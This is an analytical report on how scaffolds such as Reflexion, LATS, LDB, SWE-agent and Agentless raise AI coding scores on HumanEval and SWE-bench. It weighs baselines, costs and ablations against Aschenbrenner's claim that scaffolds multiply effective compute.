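# Scaffolding gains on HumanEval and SWE-bench, and whether they multiply effective compute

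## The claim that scaffolds multiply effective compute, and the terms needed to judge it

A large language model takes in text and returns text. To make one useful for programming, developers usually wrap it in a scaffold, an ordinary program that gives the model instructions, runs the code it writes, passes back the error messages and determines when to stop. A model in a good scaffold scores much higher on coding tests than the same model answering once. Most of the evidence comes from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects.

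Nobody disputes that scaffolds raise scores, but people disagree about how to count the increase. Many forecasts of AI progress extrapolate from the compute used to train models. The claim that scaffolds multiply effective compute puts a scaffold's gain in the same terms, as if the model had been trained with several times more compute.

### Aschenbrenner's claim

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known statement of this view in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series he published in June 2024. In its opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he attributes recent progress to three sources: bigger training runs, more efficient training algorithms, and "unhobbling", his word for removing limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has. Unhobbling includes training a model on human feedback, prompting it to reason step by step, and giving it tools,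 longer context, and scaffolds.

He gives two results for scaffolds. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 with a simple scaffold beats GPT-4 without one. On SWE-bench, GPT-4 solves about 2% of the tasks alone and 14–23% with the scaffold of Devin, a coding agent from the startup Cognition. (*Introducing Devin* gives Devin's score as 13%.) He then cites a survey for the claim that techniques like these typically bring effective-compute gains of 5–30x on many benchmarks.

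The survey is *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), and the 5–30x range appears in Epoch AI's summary of it. The range covers five kinds of technique, including prompting and fine-tuning, so it is not an estimate for scaffolds alone.

Whether the range carries over matters a lot. Aschenbrenner counts in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten, so 5x is about 0.7 OOMs and 30x is about 1.5. He estimates that training compute grows by roughly 0.5 OOMs a year, so a scaffold worth 5–30x would equal about one and a half to three years of that growth.

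Aschenbrenner calls unhobbling the hardest of the three sources to quantify. He concedes that it is "hard to put these on a unified effective compute scale" with the other two, though he thinks the gains are of roughly similar size. He estimates that "base effective compute" grew by 4.5–6 OOMs from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and his best guess for the following four years is another 5 OOMs, or 100,000x. Both figures leave out unhobbling, which he describes separately as a step change in usefulness. But earlier in the same chapter he proposes to trace all three sources in units of effective compute, which could lead readers to multiply the 100,000x by 5–30x, a step he doesn't take himself.

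He also cites results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which scores on its agent tasks rose from 5% with the base GPT-4 model to 20% with GPT-4 as released, and then to nearly 40%. The last increase came from better post-training, tools and scaffolds together, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

### Training, inference and effective compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run that produces a model. Aschenbrenner uses Epoch AI's estimates, which put GPT-2 at about 4×10²¹ operations and GPT-4 at between 8×10²⁴ and 4×10²⁵. The developer uses this compute once per model. Inference compute is what it takes to run the finished model on a task, so it is used again for every task. A scaffold doesn't change training compute, but it usually adds inference compute because it calls the model many times where a plain prompt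 calls it once. Epoch AI estimates that the most compute-intensive techniques in the survey increase inference compute by up to about 100x.

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for the quality of the methods. Suppose a model needs 10²⁴ operations of training to score 60% on a test, and a new training method reaches 60% with 5×10²³. Because the new method needs half the compute, a run of 10²⁴ operations with it counts as 2×10²⁴ with the old method, so effective compute doubles. If the developer also triples the size of the run, effective compute rises sixfold. This calculation is valid only if the factor of two also holds for larger runs and other scores.

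Davidson and colleagues extended the idea to techniques that developers apply after training. Their compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is how many times more training compute a model would need to perform as well without the technique as it does with it.

### What a scaffold contains

A scaffold for fixing bugs, for example, runs a control loop that sends the model a bug report, carries out whatever action the model requests, sends back the result, and repeats until the model submits an answer or the budget runs out. The model acts through tools, such as a terminal, a file editor or a search command. Since a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, the scaffold also manages context by choosing which files to fetch, shortening the history when it grows too long, and storing notes for later steps. If an attempt fails, the scaffold may retry, either from scratch or with the error message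 and the model's own comments on what went wrong. If it has several candidate answers, it selects one, for instance by running tests, taking a majority vote or having a model rank them.

Writers define "scaffolding" differently. Davidson and colleagues use the term only for programs that structure a model's reasoning and the flow of information between copies of it. They put tools, prompts and the choice among solutions into separate categories, though they admit that the categories overlap. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in a later analysis of agent benchmarks, count all of these as parts of the scaffold. The wider definition suits coding agents better, because one program usually contains all the parts and a published score reflects their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues could not separate the contributions of the parts in their own data.

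### A HumanEval problem

Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote the 164 HumanEval problems by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), because they had trained their models on a large fraction of GitHub, which already contains solutions to many published exercises.

In one HumanEval problem, the model receives the opening line of a Python function and a description asking it to return the sum of all the odd elements in even positions of a list. The description includes examples, such as the list 5, 8, 7, 1, for which the answer is 12 because Python counts positions from zero and the even positions hold 5 and 7. The model writes the body of the function. A grading program then runs the function in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the host machine from faulty or malicious code. It applies unit tests, which call the function on known inputs and check the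 outputs. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average. Codex, the 12-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues introduced, had a 17% chance of passing this problem with a single answer.

Because a model generates its answers partly at random, it matters how many it may give. The metric pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. Chen and colleagues generated n = 200 answers per problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged this quantity over all problems:

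1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the probability that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

Codex scored 28.8% at pass@1 and 70.2% at pass@100. Pass@100 counts a problem as solved if any of 100 answers passes the tests, but a user without the tests would not know which answer to take. Codex-S, a further fine-tuned version, scored 37.7% at pass@1 and 77.5% at pass@100. When Chen and colleagues selected from its 100 answers without using the tests, by taking the one with the highest average log-probability per token, it scored 44.5%. Getting most of the gain from pass@1 to pass@100 therefore requires a way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

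### A SWE-bench issue, and the versions of the benchmark

A SWE-bench task is a repair to an existing project. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 issues from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, each with a fix that the project's developers had accepted. The input is the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the codebase, which averages 438,000 lines. The output is a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change.

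One issue comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. A user reports that Sphinx formats the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain configuration setting is on. Jimenez and colleagues gave the issue to SWE-Llama, a model they had fine-tuned for such work, along with the full contents of the files edited in the real fix. The model changed the right function, but its version behaved as if the setting were always on. The grading program applied the patch to the old codebase and ran the project's tests. A test that builds documentation with the setting off failed, so the issue counted as unresolved.

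Two groups of tests decide the result. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the developers' own fix, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. Pass-to-pass tests passed before and should still pass, so they check whether the patch breaks something else. The model sees neither group. A system's resolve rate is the share of issues for which its patch passes every test in both groups.

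Jimenez and colleagues used no agent. They either chose files with a keyword search or gave the model the files that the real fix had edited. Given the edited files, GPT-4 resolved 1.74% of a random quarter of the issues, which is probably the source of Aschenbrenner's "about 2%". When they cut those files down to the lines around the true edit, GPT-4 resolved 3.4% of the full set. So even the baseline in the claim depends on context handling, because choosing which of the 438,000 lines to give the model can by itself roughly double the score.

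The name SWE-bench now covers several collections, and their scores are not interchangeable.

| Version | Issues | How it differs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full (2023) | 2,294 | The original set, from 12 Python projects |
| Lite | 300 | A cheaper subset of more self-contained issues, mainly bug fixes |
| Verified (2024) | 500 | A subset that software developers screened for clear descriptions and fair tests |
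| Pro (2025) | 1,865 (731 public) | New problems, with expanded descriptions |

To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had 93 developers label 1,699 of the original issues, three to an issue (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). It discarded any issue in which at least one developer found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of them. Some of the discarded issues were close to impossible. One had a test that could be passed only by matching the exact wording of a warning message that the issue never mentioned. With the same scaffold, the best open-source one, GPT-4o resolved 16% of the full set and 33.2% of Verified. OpenAI found that scores also rose among issues of similar difficulty, so the doubling does not come only from a larger share of easy issues.

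Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The default view of Verified on SWE-bench's own leaderboard shows every model running in the same small scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) is a separate collection that includes 276 problems from startups' private code and 858 that its makers hold back to test for overfitting. *SWE-Replay* (2026) describes its public part as harder than Verified and more varied in projects and programming languages.

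### When a gain counts as a multiplier

A scaffold counts as a multiplier on effective compute only if its gain can be expressed as an amount of training compute, holds across models and tasks, and combines with other gains by multiplication. A scaffold can double a benchmark score without meeting these conditions.

Expressing the gain in training compute means finding the larger training run that would have produced the same score without the scaffold. Sometimes no such run exists. Davidson and colleagues declined to give a CEG for many scaffolds because the bare model cannot do the task at all. For example, a model that only returns text will not operate laboratory equipment, however long it trains. Even when a number exists, it covers only training compute. A larger model and a small model in a scaffold may reach the same score at very different costs per task.

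More training compute tends to help on a wide range of tasks, so calling scaffolds a multiplier on effective compute implies that they do too. Davidson and colleagues warn that a technique with a CEG of 5 on one benchmark is not as useful overall as five times the training compute, since many techniques work only in one domain. Gundlach and colleagues found that switching scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, improved some models' performance and worsened that of others. Ordinary algorithmic advances, they note, help essentially every model to a similar degree.

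Adding OOMs is the same as multiplying factors. Suppose that a scaffold which reruns failing code is worth 10x, and that a new training method which teaches a model to check its code before answering is worth 5x. Together they should be worth 50x. But if both fix the same mistakes, a model with both may do no better than one with the scaffold alone, in which case the combined gain is 10x. Multiplying can also underestimate the gain. Davidson and colleagues note that step-by-step prompting typically helps larger models more, so a gain measured on a small model may understate what the technique adds to a large one. They left open how the gains change as training compute grows, and how much improvement the techniques can provide together.

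## How scaffolds raise HumanEval scores

Reflexion, LATS and LDB are well-known scaffolds from 2023 and 2024 that researchers tested on HumanEval. All three run the model's program on a few tests before submitting it, and prompt the model to try again if a test fails. They differ in where those tests come from and in how much information about the failure they give the model. The hidden tests that determine the score should play no part in this loop.

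### Reflexion

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, have the model write its own tests. On a HumanEval problem the scaffold works like this:

1. The model reads the description and writes tests for the function. The scaffold discards any that are not valid Python and keeps up to six.
2. The model writes the function, and the scaffold runs it on those tests.
3. If every test passes, the scaffold submits the program. Otherwise the model sees the results and writes a short explanation of what went wrong.
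4. The model writes a new version with the old program, the test results and its explanation in the prompt. The scaffold then runs the tests again.

With this loop, GPT-4's score rose from 80.1% to 91.0%.

The model can write incorrect tests, and Shinn and colleagues measured how often its tests gave the wrong result. On HumanEval, only 1.4% of the programs that passed the self-written tests failed the hidden ones, but 40% of the programs that failed the self-written tests were correct. On MBPP, another collection of short Python problems, 16.3% of the programs that passed the self-written tests were wrong, and Reflexion scored 77.1%, below the 80.1% that GPT-4 scored without it.

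### LATS

Reflexion revises one program at a time. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) introduced LATS, which keeps a tree of programs and can go back to an earlier one when a revision turns out badly. LATS adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which researchers had used successfully to play Go.

In each round, the scaffold starts at the top of the tree and moves down, at each level choosing the program s with the highest value of

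UCT(s) = V(s) + w √(ln N(p) / N(s))

V(s) is the estimated quality of the program, N(s) is the number of times the search has visited it, N(p) is the number of times the search has visited its parent (the version it revises), and w is a weight, normally 1. The formula gives higher scores to programs with high estimated quality or few visits. If the parent has had 8 visits, a program with a quality of 0.75 and 4 visits scores 1.47, and a program with a quality of 0.5 and 1 visit scores 1.94, so the search picks the weaker but less explored program.

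The model then writes five revisions of the chosen program, and the scaffold runs each on tests that the model wrote earlier (four tests for GPT-4, six for GPT-3.5). It estimates the quality of each revision as

V(s) = 0.8 × LM(s) + 0.2 × SC(s)

where LM(s) is the model's own rating of the program after seeing the test results, and SC(s) is higher when the model has produced the same answer several times. The share of tests passed then updates the estimates for the program and its ancestors. After a failure the model also writes a reflection, as in Reflexion, which goes into later prompts. The search runs for up to eight rounds, or about 40 programs, and submits the one with the highest value.

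Zhou and colleagues call these operations selection, expansion, evaluation, backpropagation and reflection. The general algorithm also has a simulation step that continues a partial solution to its end. They skip this step for programming because every node already holds a complete program.

LATS raised GPT-4 from 80.1% to 92.7%. For GPT-3.5 they report a rise from 46.9% to 83.8%.

### LDB, and one problem from failure to repair

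*LDB* (Zhong, Wang and Shang, 2024) takes its tests from the examples in the problem description, so the model doesn't have to invent any. It also gives the model information about how the program failed, similar to what human programmers often get by pausing a faulty program partway through and looking at its variables.

One HumanEval problem asks for a function that checks whether a list of numbers is in ascending order. A number may appear twice, but the function must reject a list in which any number appears more than twice. GPT-3.5's first program checked the order correctly but rejected every list with a repeated number, so it failed one of the examples. It would return False for the list 1, 2, 2, 3, where the right answer is True.

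LDB ran the program again on the failing example. It divided the run into basic blocks (stretches of code with no branches) and recorded the value of each variable after each block. It then asked the model whether each block did what the description required. The model accepted blocks 0 to 4, which check the order, and rejected block 5, which contained the condition `lst.count(x) > 1`. The model then proposed changing the 1 to a 2. The new program passed the examples and then the hidden tests. If it had failed an example, LDB would have repeated the process, up to ten times in all.

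GPT-3.5 scored 73.8% with its first programs and 82.9% after debugging.

### The reported gains and their baselines

The table gives the scores from the three papers, with the same model in both columns.

| Scaffold | Model | Without scaffold | With scaffold | Baseline used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reflexion | GPT-4 | 80.1% | 91.0% | One answer, no worked examples in the prompt |
| Reflexion | StarChat-beta, a weaker open model | 26% | 26% | Average of eight trials |
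| LATS | GPT-3.5 | 46.9% | 83.8% | A prompt to reason step by step |
| LATS | GPT-4 | 80.1% | 92.7% | Same figure as in the Reflexion paper |
| LDB | GPT-3.5 | 73.8% | 82.9% | First program, before debugging |
| LDB | CodeLlama 34B | 49.4% | 55.5% | First program, before debugging |
| LDB | StarCoder 15B | 39.0% | 39.6% | First program, before debugging |

The largest gain, 37 points for GPT-3.5 with LATS, depends heavily on a low baseline. Zhong and colleagues got 73.8% from GPT-3.5 without a scaffold, 27 points more than the baseline in the LATS paper. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) later compared GPT-3.5 with and without LATS under the same conditions. The model scored 73.9% alone and 80.4% with LATS, a gain of 6.5 points. With an older version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023, the gain was 2.2 points.

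Published baselines for GPT-4 range even more widely. OpenAI reported 67.0% when it released the model in March 2023. Zhong and colleagues reported 75.0%, Shinn and colleagues 80.1%, and Kapoor and colleagues 86.5% for the June 2023 version and 89.6% for the April 2024 version. Some of the spread is because OpenAI changed the model several times under the same name. The prompts and problem sets also differ. Three of the 164 problems come without examples, so Shinn and colleagues left them out, while Zhong and colleagues wrote examples for them.

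The model version probably doesn't explain the 75.0%. Zhong and colleagues used a GPT-4 version from November 2023, and Kapoor and colleagues got at least 86.5% from both an earlier and a later version, using the simple prompting code that came with LDB. Kapoor and colleagues list the 75.0% as an underreported baseline among the evaluation problems they found.

Scores with scaffolds fell when Kapoor and colleagues reran them. Reflexion with GPT-4 fell from 91.0% to 87.8%, and LATS with GPT-4 fell from 94.4% in the version of the paper they checked to 88.0%. About three points of the LATS difference came from an error in the evaluation code, which ran only part of the hidden test suite on some problems and so accepted some wrong programs. The LATS team had also left out four problems, one of them because of an execution error, and said they would correct the manuscript. The score in the conference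 version, which covers all 164 problems, is 92.7%. Kapoor and colleagues attributed such discrepancies in large part to the lack of a standard way to evaluate agents on HumanEval.

### Andrew Ng's 95.1%

The most widely repeated HumanEval figure for a scaffold comes from a 2024 letter by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, *Agentic Design Patterns Part 1*. With a single answer, he reports, GPT-3.5 scores 48.1% and GPT-4 scores 67.0%, while GPT-3.5 in an agent loop scores "up to 95.1%". By these figures, the scaffold adds up to 47 percentage points to GPT-3.5's score, compared with 19 from switching to GPT-4.

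The text of the letter cites no paper for the 95.1%, but the number very probably comes from the LDB paper, which reports the same figure. Zhong and colleagues got it by using GPT-3.5 to debug programs that Reflexion had already produced. They said GPT-3.5 had written those programs, but Kapoor and colleagues looked at the files and found that GPT-4 had. Zhong and colleagues acknowledged this.

If this is Ng's source, most of the 95.1% is due to GPT-4. The programs scored 91.5% before GPT-3.5 debugged them, and debugging added 3.6 points. When GPT-3.5 both wrote and debugged the programs, LDB scored 82.9%. In the reruns, LDB scored 88.9% when combined with Reflexion and 80.2% with GPT-3.5 alone.

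Aschenbrenner states that GPT-3.5 with a simple scaffold beats GPT-4 without one. The LATS paper supports this, with 83.8% for GPT-3.5 in LATS and 80.1% for plain GPT-4. GPT-3.5 in LDB also beat the 67.0% reported at GPT-4's release, but this is weak evidence because plain GPT-3.5 beat 67.0% in later tests too. When Kapoor and colleagues tested the scaffolds and plain models together, no scaffold that used only GPT-3.5 matched plain GPT-4. The best one scored 80.4% against GPT-4's 89.6% with the April 2024 setup, and 82.1% against 86.5% with the June 2023 versions.

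### Where the gain comes from

This kind of scaffold gives the model more attempts, a way to check them, and information about what failed. The papers contain some evidence on how much each contributes.

Extra attempts can help a lot when there is a reliable way to check them. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a competitive programming system that solved close to 0% of problems with one attempt, over 15% with a thousand, and over 30% with a million. A problem counted as solved if one of the system's ten best answers was right. Without a good check, a scaffold cannot reliably select a correct attempt. This is also why Codex gained much less from 100 answers when Chen and colleagues had to choose among them without the tests.

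The examples in a HumanEval description are a good check on a program because they resemble the hidden tests. A correct program always passes correct examples, so a scaffold that retries only when an example fails never discards a correct program. Tests that the model writes itself can be wrong and reject correct programs. With Reflexion, which uses such tests, two in five of the rejected programs were correct, and retrying them risked breaking working code.

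Shinn and colleagues also removed parts of Reflexion to see what happened. They used GPT-4 on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into the programming language Rust:

| Tests | Written reflection | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

Without tests, the model could not detect when a program was finished, and it kept editing programs that already worked. Tests without a written reflection did not improve results either. This suggests that GPT-4 needed to interpret the test failures before it could use them, though a difference of eight points here is only four problems.

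Zhong and colleagues compared LDB, which gives the model a runtime trace, with Self-Debugging, an earlier method in which the model explains its code line by line or reasons through the execution without seeing the real values. With GPT-3.5, Self-Debugging reached 81.1% and LDB 82.9%. About four-fifths of LDB's 9.1-point gain was therefore achievable by debugging without the trace, and the remaining 1.8 points amount to three problems.

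It is less clear how far a check like this carries over to ordinary programming, where requests often come without examples. Zhong and colleagues say LDB can't work without correct test cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends calling a retry method "oracle-assisted" if it retries only because the evaluator knows the answer is wrong. Retries based on HumanEval's examples don't depend on the evaluator's knowledge, since the examples are part of the prompt. But the scores are still for tasks that come with a small, correct test suite.

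### Retrying without an elaborate agent

If most of the gain comes from extra attempts and a good check, a very simple scaffold should do nearly as well as LATS or LDB. Kapoor and colleagues tested this with three baselines, all of which use the examples in the problem description as the check:

- Retry asks the model the same question up to five times and stops when a program passes the examples. The temperature, which controls how random the answers are, stays at zero. Even then GPT-4 doesn't always give the same answer.
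- Warming does the same but raises the temperature, from 0 on the first attempt to 0.3 on the next two and 0.5 on the last two, so that the attempts differ more.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model, Llama-3 8B, and moves to GPT-3.5, then Llama-3 70B, then GPT-4 each time a program fails an example.

None of these methods gives the model an error message or prompts it to reflect. Kapoor and colleagues ran each method five times on all 164 problems and recorded the total price of the model calls. They then repeated the experiment with the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

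| Method | Accuracy, April 2024 setup | Cost | Accuracy, June 2023 versions | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 73.9% | $0.05 | 75.2% | $0.04 |
| LDB (GPT-3.5) | 80.2% | $0.63 | 82.1% | $0.68 |
| LATS (GPT-3.5) | 80.4% | $9.49 | 77.4% | $8.97 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 | 87.6% | $0.42 |
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6% | $1.93 | 86.5% | $2.94 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 | 80.2% | $8.29 |
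| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 | 83.5% | $360.02 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 | 88.8% | $3.95 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 | 90.6% | $3.88 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 | 91.2% | $9.31 |

With the April 2024 setup, warming and LDB are 0.1 points apart, less than one problem, and their ranges over the five runs overlap almost completely. LDB costs 2.6 times as much as warming, which costs only about a quarter more than GPT-4 alone because most programs pass the examples at the first attempt. The LDB paper did not test LDB with GPT-4 in both roles, so the strongest elaborate agent in the comparison is a combination that Kapoor and colleagues put together.

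With both versions of GPT-4, Reflexion and LATS scored lower than the model did without a scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues don't explain why, but a likely cause is that both scaffolds rely on tests the model writes itself, whereas retry, warming and LDB use the examples in the problem description. LATS also scored lower than warming, though it cost over 50 times as much.

Escalation scored higher than LDB with GPT-3.5 at less than half the cost. With the April 2024 setup, it scored lower than GPT-4 alone because the cheaper models sometimes wrote programs that passed the examples but failed the hidden tests.

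Kapoor and colleagues say it is still an open question whether reflection and debugging help with writing code, because the papers that proposed these methods had not compared them with adequate simple baselines. They recommend reporting cost alongside accuracy, since repeated attempts can raise accuracy without any advance in design. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes the same recommendation but cites only one re-evaluation study. A later and broader evaluation, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), includes a case in which costs differed by a factor of nine and accuracy by two percentage points.

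### The case for the elaborate agents

These results may not hold for weaker models. In the LDB paper, Zhong and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to compare the agent with repeated sampling, which is close to the retry baseline. Repeated sampling stopped improving much after two or three rounds, while LDB kept improving through ten. Kapoor and colleagues ran retry and warming only with GPT-4. Asking again may be enough for a strong model that nearly had the answer, while a weaker model may need to see what went wrong.

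Zhou and colleagues compared methods at a fixed number of attempts, though on a different task, HotPotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. GPT-3.5 answered 42% correctly when it could make 250 independent attempts. LATS answered 63% correctly with 50 rounds of five branches, the same nominal budget. The tree search therefore improved on repeated attempts alone, but the agent learned after each attempt whether its answer was right, and few real tasks provide that feedback.

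The LATS paper accepts that the method needs more computation than simpler ones, and recommends it for difficult tasks or where performance matters more than efficiency. It notes that users can reduce the number of branches, and predicts that inference will become cheaper. In its tests, LATS used about 173,000 tokens (the word pieces that models process) per solved HotPotQA question, compared with 210,000 for an earlier tree search. This shows that LATS is efficient for a tree search, but it doesn't rule out the objection that retrying may be enough.

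On the hardest Rust problems, Reflexion's written reflection helped where tests alone did not, which fits the LDB curve. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such methods may prove useful on harder programming tasks, and mention SWE-bench. The two sides therefore disagree less than it seems from the headline numbers. Retrying matches the best agent when GPT-4 works on HumanEval, and there is some evidence that more elaborate methods do better when the first attempts usually fail.

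### Why HumanEval can no longer settle the question

More experiments on HumanEval would probably not resolve this. GPT-4 alone, at 89.6%, fails about 17 of the 164 problems, and with warming it fails about 11, so even a perfect scaffold would beat warming by only about seven points. Small differences are also hard to interpret on a test of this size. If the problems are a sample from a larger pool, a score of 90% has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 164), or about 2.3 points. Comparing two methods on the same problems reduces the error somewhat, but a difference of one or two points is still weak evidence that one method is better.

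Contamination makes the scores harder to trust, because the problems have been public since 2021 and later models may well have trained on them. Kapoor and colleagues repeated their experiment with the June 2023 models because newer versions might have been trained on more of the benchmark, and the simple baselines remained competitive with the elaborate agents. Contamination between June 2023 and April 2024 therefore can't explain their result, but earlier contamination might, since even the older models came out about two years after HumanEval. A model that has memorized a solution doesn't need a scaffold, so contamination could hide a gain that would appear on new problems.

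The hidden tests also miss some wrong programs. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Liu, Xia and colleagues introduced EvalPlus, which provides about 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, and found that many programs that had passed the original tests were wrong. This is a particular concern for scaffolds that retry until the examples pass, because they select programs that handle a few typical inputs, and a short hidden test suite may not reveal that those programs fail on unusual ones.

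Scaffolds have even less room to raise the scores of newer models. In June 2024, Anthropic reported 92.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet without a scaffold, about the same as GPT-4 with retry. The leading models of 2026 are several generations newer, so a scaffold has only a handful of HumanEval problems left to fix.

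## How scaffolds raise SWE-bench scores

A HumanEval prompt contains everything the model needs to write the function, so a scaffold can only add more attempts and ways to check them. A SWE-bench issue comes with a whole codebase, so a scaffold can also help the model find the right code, change it and test the change. This gives the scaffold much more room to raise the score.

### Why a single model call does so badly

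The first SWE-bench results, from 2023, came from single model calls. Jimenez and colleagues ranked the project's files against the text of each issue using BM25, a standard search formula that scores a document by how many words it shares with a query and how rare those words are. The prompt contained instructions, the issue, as many of the top-ranked files as would fit, and an example patch. The model had to answer with a finished patch. Claude 2 did best, resolving 1.96% of the issues.

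The model often never saw the code it had to change. The codebases have about 3,000 files on average, and the developers' fixes change 1.7 of them. With a limit of 13,000 tokens, which gave Claude 2 its best score, BM25 found at least one of the changed files for only 35% of issues. Raising the limit to 50,000 tokens increased this share to 58%, but Claude 2's score fell to 1.22%. Jimenez and colleagues conclude that models are bad at picking out the faulty code when the prompt contains a lot of other code.

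Many answers also failed because of their format. A patch must follow a strict layout, and only 43% of Claude 2's patches and 27% of GPT-4 Turbo's applied to the codebase without an error. With the right files in the prompt, Claude 2 resolved 4.8% of issues when it wrote patches, but only 2.2% when it rewrote whole files.

Search and format explain only part of the failure. When Jimenez and colleagues cut the right files down to the lines around the real edit, 68% of Claude 2's patches applied, but it resolved only 5.9% of issues. Most of its patches applied but didn't fix the problem or broke something else. A programmer would usually discover this by running the code, which a model can't do in a single call.

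### A loop and a fixed pipeline

Two scaffolds from 2024 tackle these problems very differently. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) lets the model work in steps. At each step, the model writes a short thought and one command, and the scaffold runs the command and returns the output. This continues until the model submits its changes. If the run has cost $4 before then, the scaffold submits whatever edits exist. The model usually begins by writing a script that reproduces the bug or searching for code mentioned in the issue. From about the fifth step, it mostly alternates between editing files and running Python.

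With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent resolved 12.47% of the full SWE-bench benchmark, compared with 1.31% for the same model with BM25 retrieval. On SWE-bench Lite, the scores were 18.0% and 2.7%. Switching from BM25 retrieval to SWE-agent raised Claude 3 Opus's score on the full benchmark from 3.79% to 10.46%.

Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo in a loop with an ordinary Linux shell and none of SWE-agent's own commands, and it resolved 11.0% of Lite. About 8 of the 15 points between retrieval and SWE-agent therefore came from working step by step in a shell, and the other 7 came from SWE-agent's commands and its handling of the history. Yang and colleagues report this second gain as 10.7 points in their introduction, but there they compare SWE-agent, which had a worked example in its prompt, with a shell agent that did not.

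Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, questioned whether the model needs to choose its own steps. Their scaffold calls GPT-4o at fixed points, and the model never determines what happens next:

1. The model reads the issue and a list of the project's files and folders, and picks the files most likely to need changes. A second search, which compares the meaning of the issue with that of pieces of code, suggests more files. The scaffold keeps three.
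2. The model sees only the headers of the classes and functions in those files, and picks the ones worth reading.
3. The model reads that code and lists the places to edit. The scaffold repeats this step to get four separate lists.
4. The model writes ten patches for each list, so there are 40 in all.
5. The model writes scripts that should reproduce the bug. The scaffold runs one of them and the project's existing tests on the patches, and then takes a vote among the patches that do best.

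Agentless resolved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite at an average cost of $0.70, compared with 18.3% at $2.53 for SWE-agent with GPT-4o. A scaffold can therefore produce a large gain without letting the model direct the work. But the comparison doesn't show that a pipeline is better than a loop, because Agentless selects from 40 patches and SWE-agent submits the result of a single run.

### Finding the code

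Yang and colleagues changed one part of SWE-agent at a time and ran each version with GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 Lite issues:

| Version of SWE-agent | Resolved |
| --- | --- |
| Standard | 18.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| File viewer shows 30 lines instead of 100 | 14.3% |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Edit command without syntax check | 15.0% |
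| Full history kept in the prompt | 15.0% |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |

With 300 issues, one percentage point is three issues, and a score of 18% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The smallest differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

SWE-agent has commands that search for file names and for text within files, and they list up to 50 matches. If there are more, the scaffold shows none of them and suggests a narrower search. Removing these commands lowered the score by only 2.3 points, presumably because the model could still search with the shell. Replacing them with a search that shows one match at a time, as many text editors do, lowered it by 6 points. This was worse than having no search commands because the model tended to step through every match until it had used up its budget or its context window.

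Agentless narrows the search in stages, and Xia and colleagues measured how often the code it kept still included the places that the developers had edited:

| Stage | Issues with the right code still included | Average lines of code kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files | 81.7% | 3,424 |
| Classes and functions | 58.3% | 698 |
| Places to edit | 48–50% for each list | 165–213 |

For about half the issues, the pipeline loses the place the developers edited before the model writes any code, although a correct fix can sometimes go elsewhere. Showing less code often helped. In the second stage, headers alone gave better results than the full text of the files (58.3% against 53.7%) and cost 2 cents instead of 15. Merging the four lists of places kept the right code for 56.3% of issues, but Agentless resolved 85 issues with the merged list and 96 with the separate lists. Separate lists may also help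 by making the patches more varied.

A loop probably has an advantage when the issue contains no clue about where the code needs to change. Xia and colleagues found that commercial agents did better than Agentless on these issues, and suggest that the agents' code search tools explain the difference.

### Editing it

SWE-agent's edit command takes the first and last lines to replace and the new text, then shows the model the changed part of the file. A linter (a program that finds errors in code without running it) checks each edit before the scaffold accepts it. If the edit introduces a serious error such as a missing bracket, the scaffold discards it, shows the model the error and asks for another attempt.

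Removing the edit command caused the largest drop in the table, from 18.0% to 10.3%. The model then had to overwrite whole files or use `sed`, a standard shell program that is awkward for multi-line changes, and neither method shows the result of an edit. This version still had SWE-agent's search commands and file viewer, but it scored about the same as the plain shell, which reached 11.0%. Those tools seem to have helped GPT-4 Turbo little without a good way to edit, so adding up the individual drops in the table would give a misleading total.

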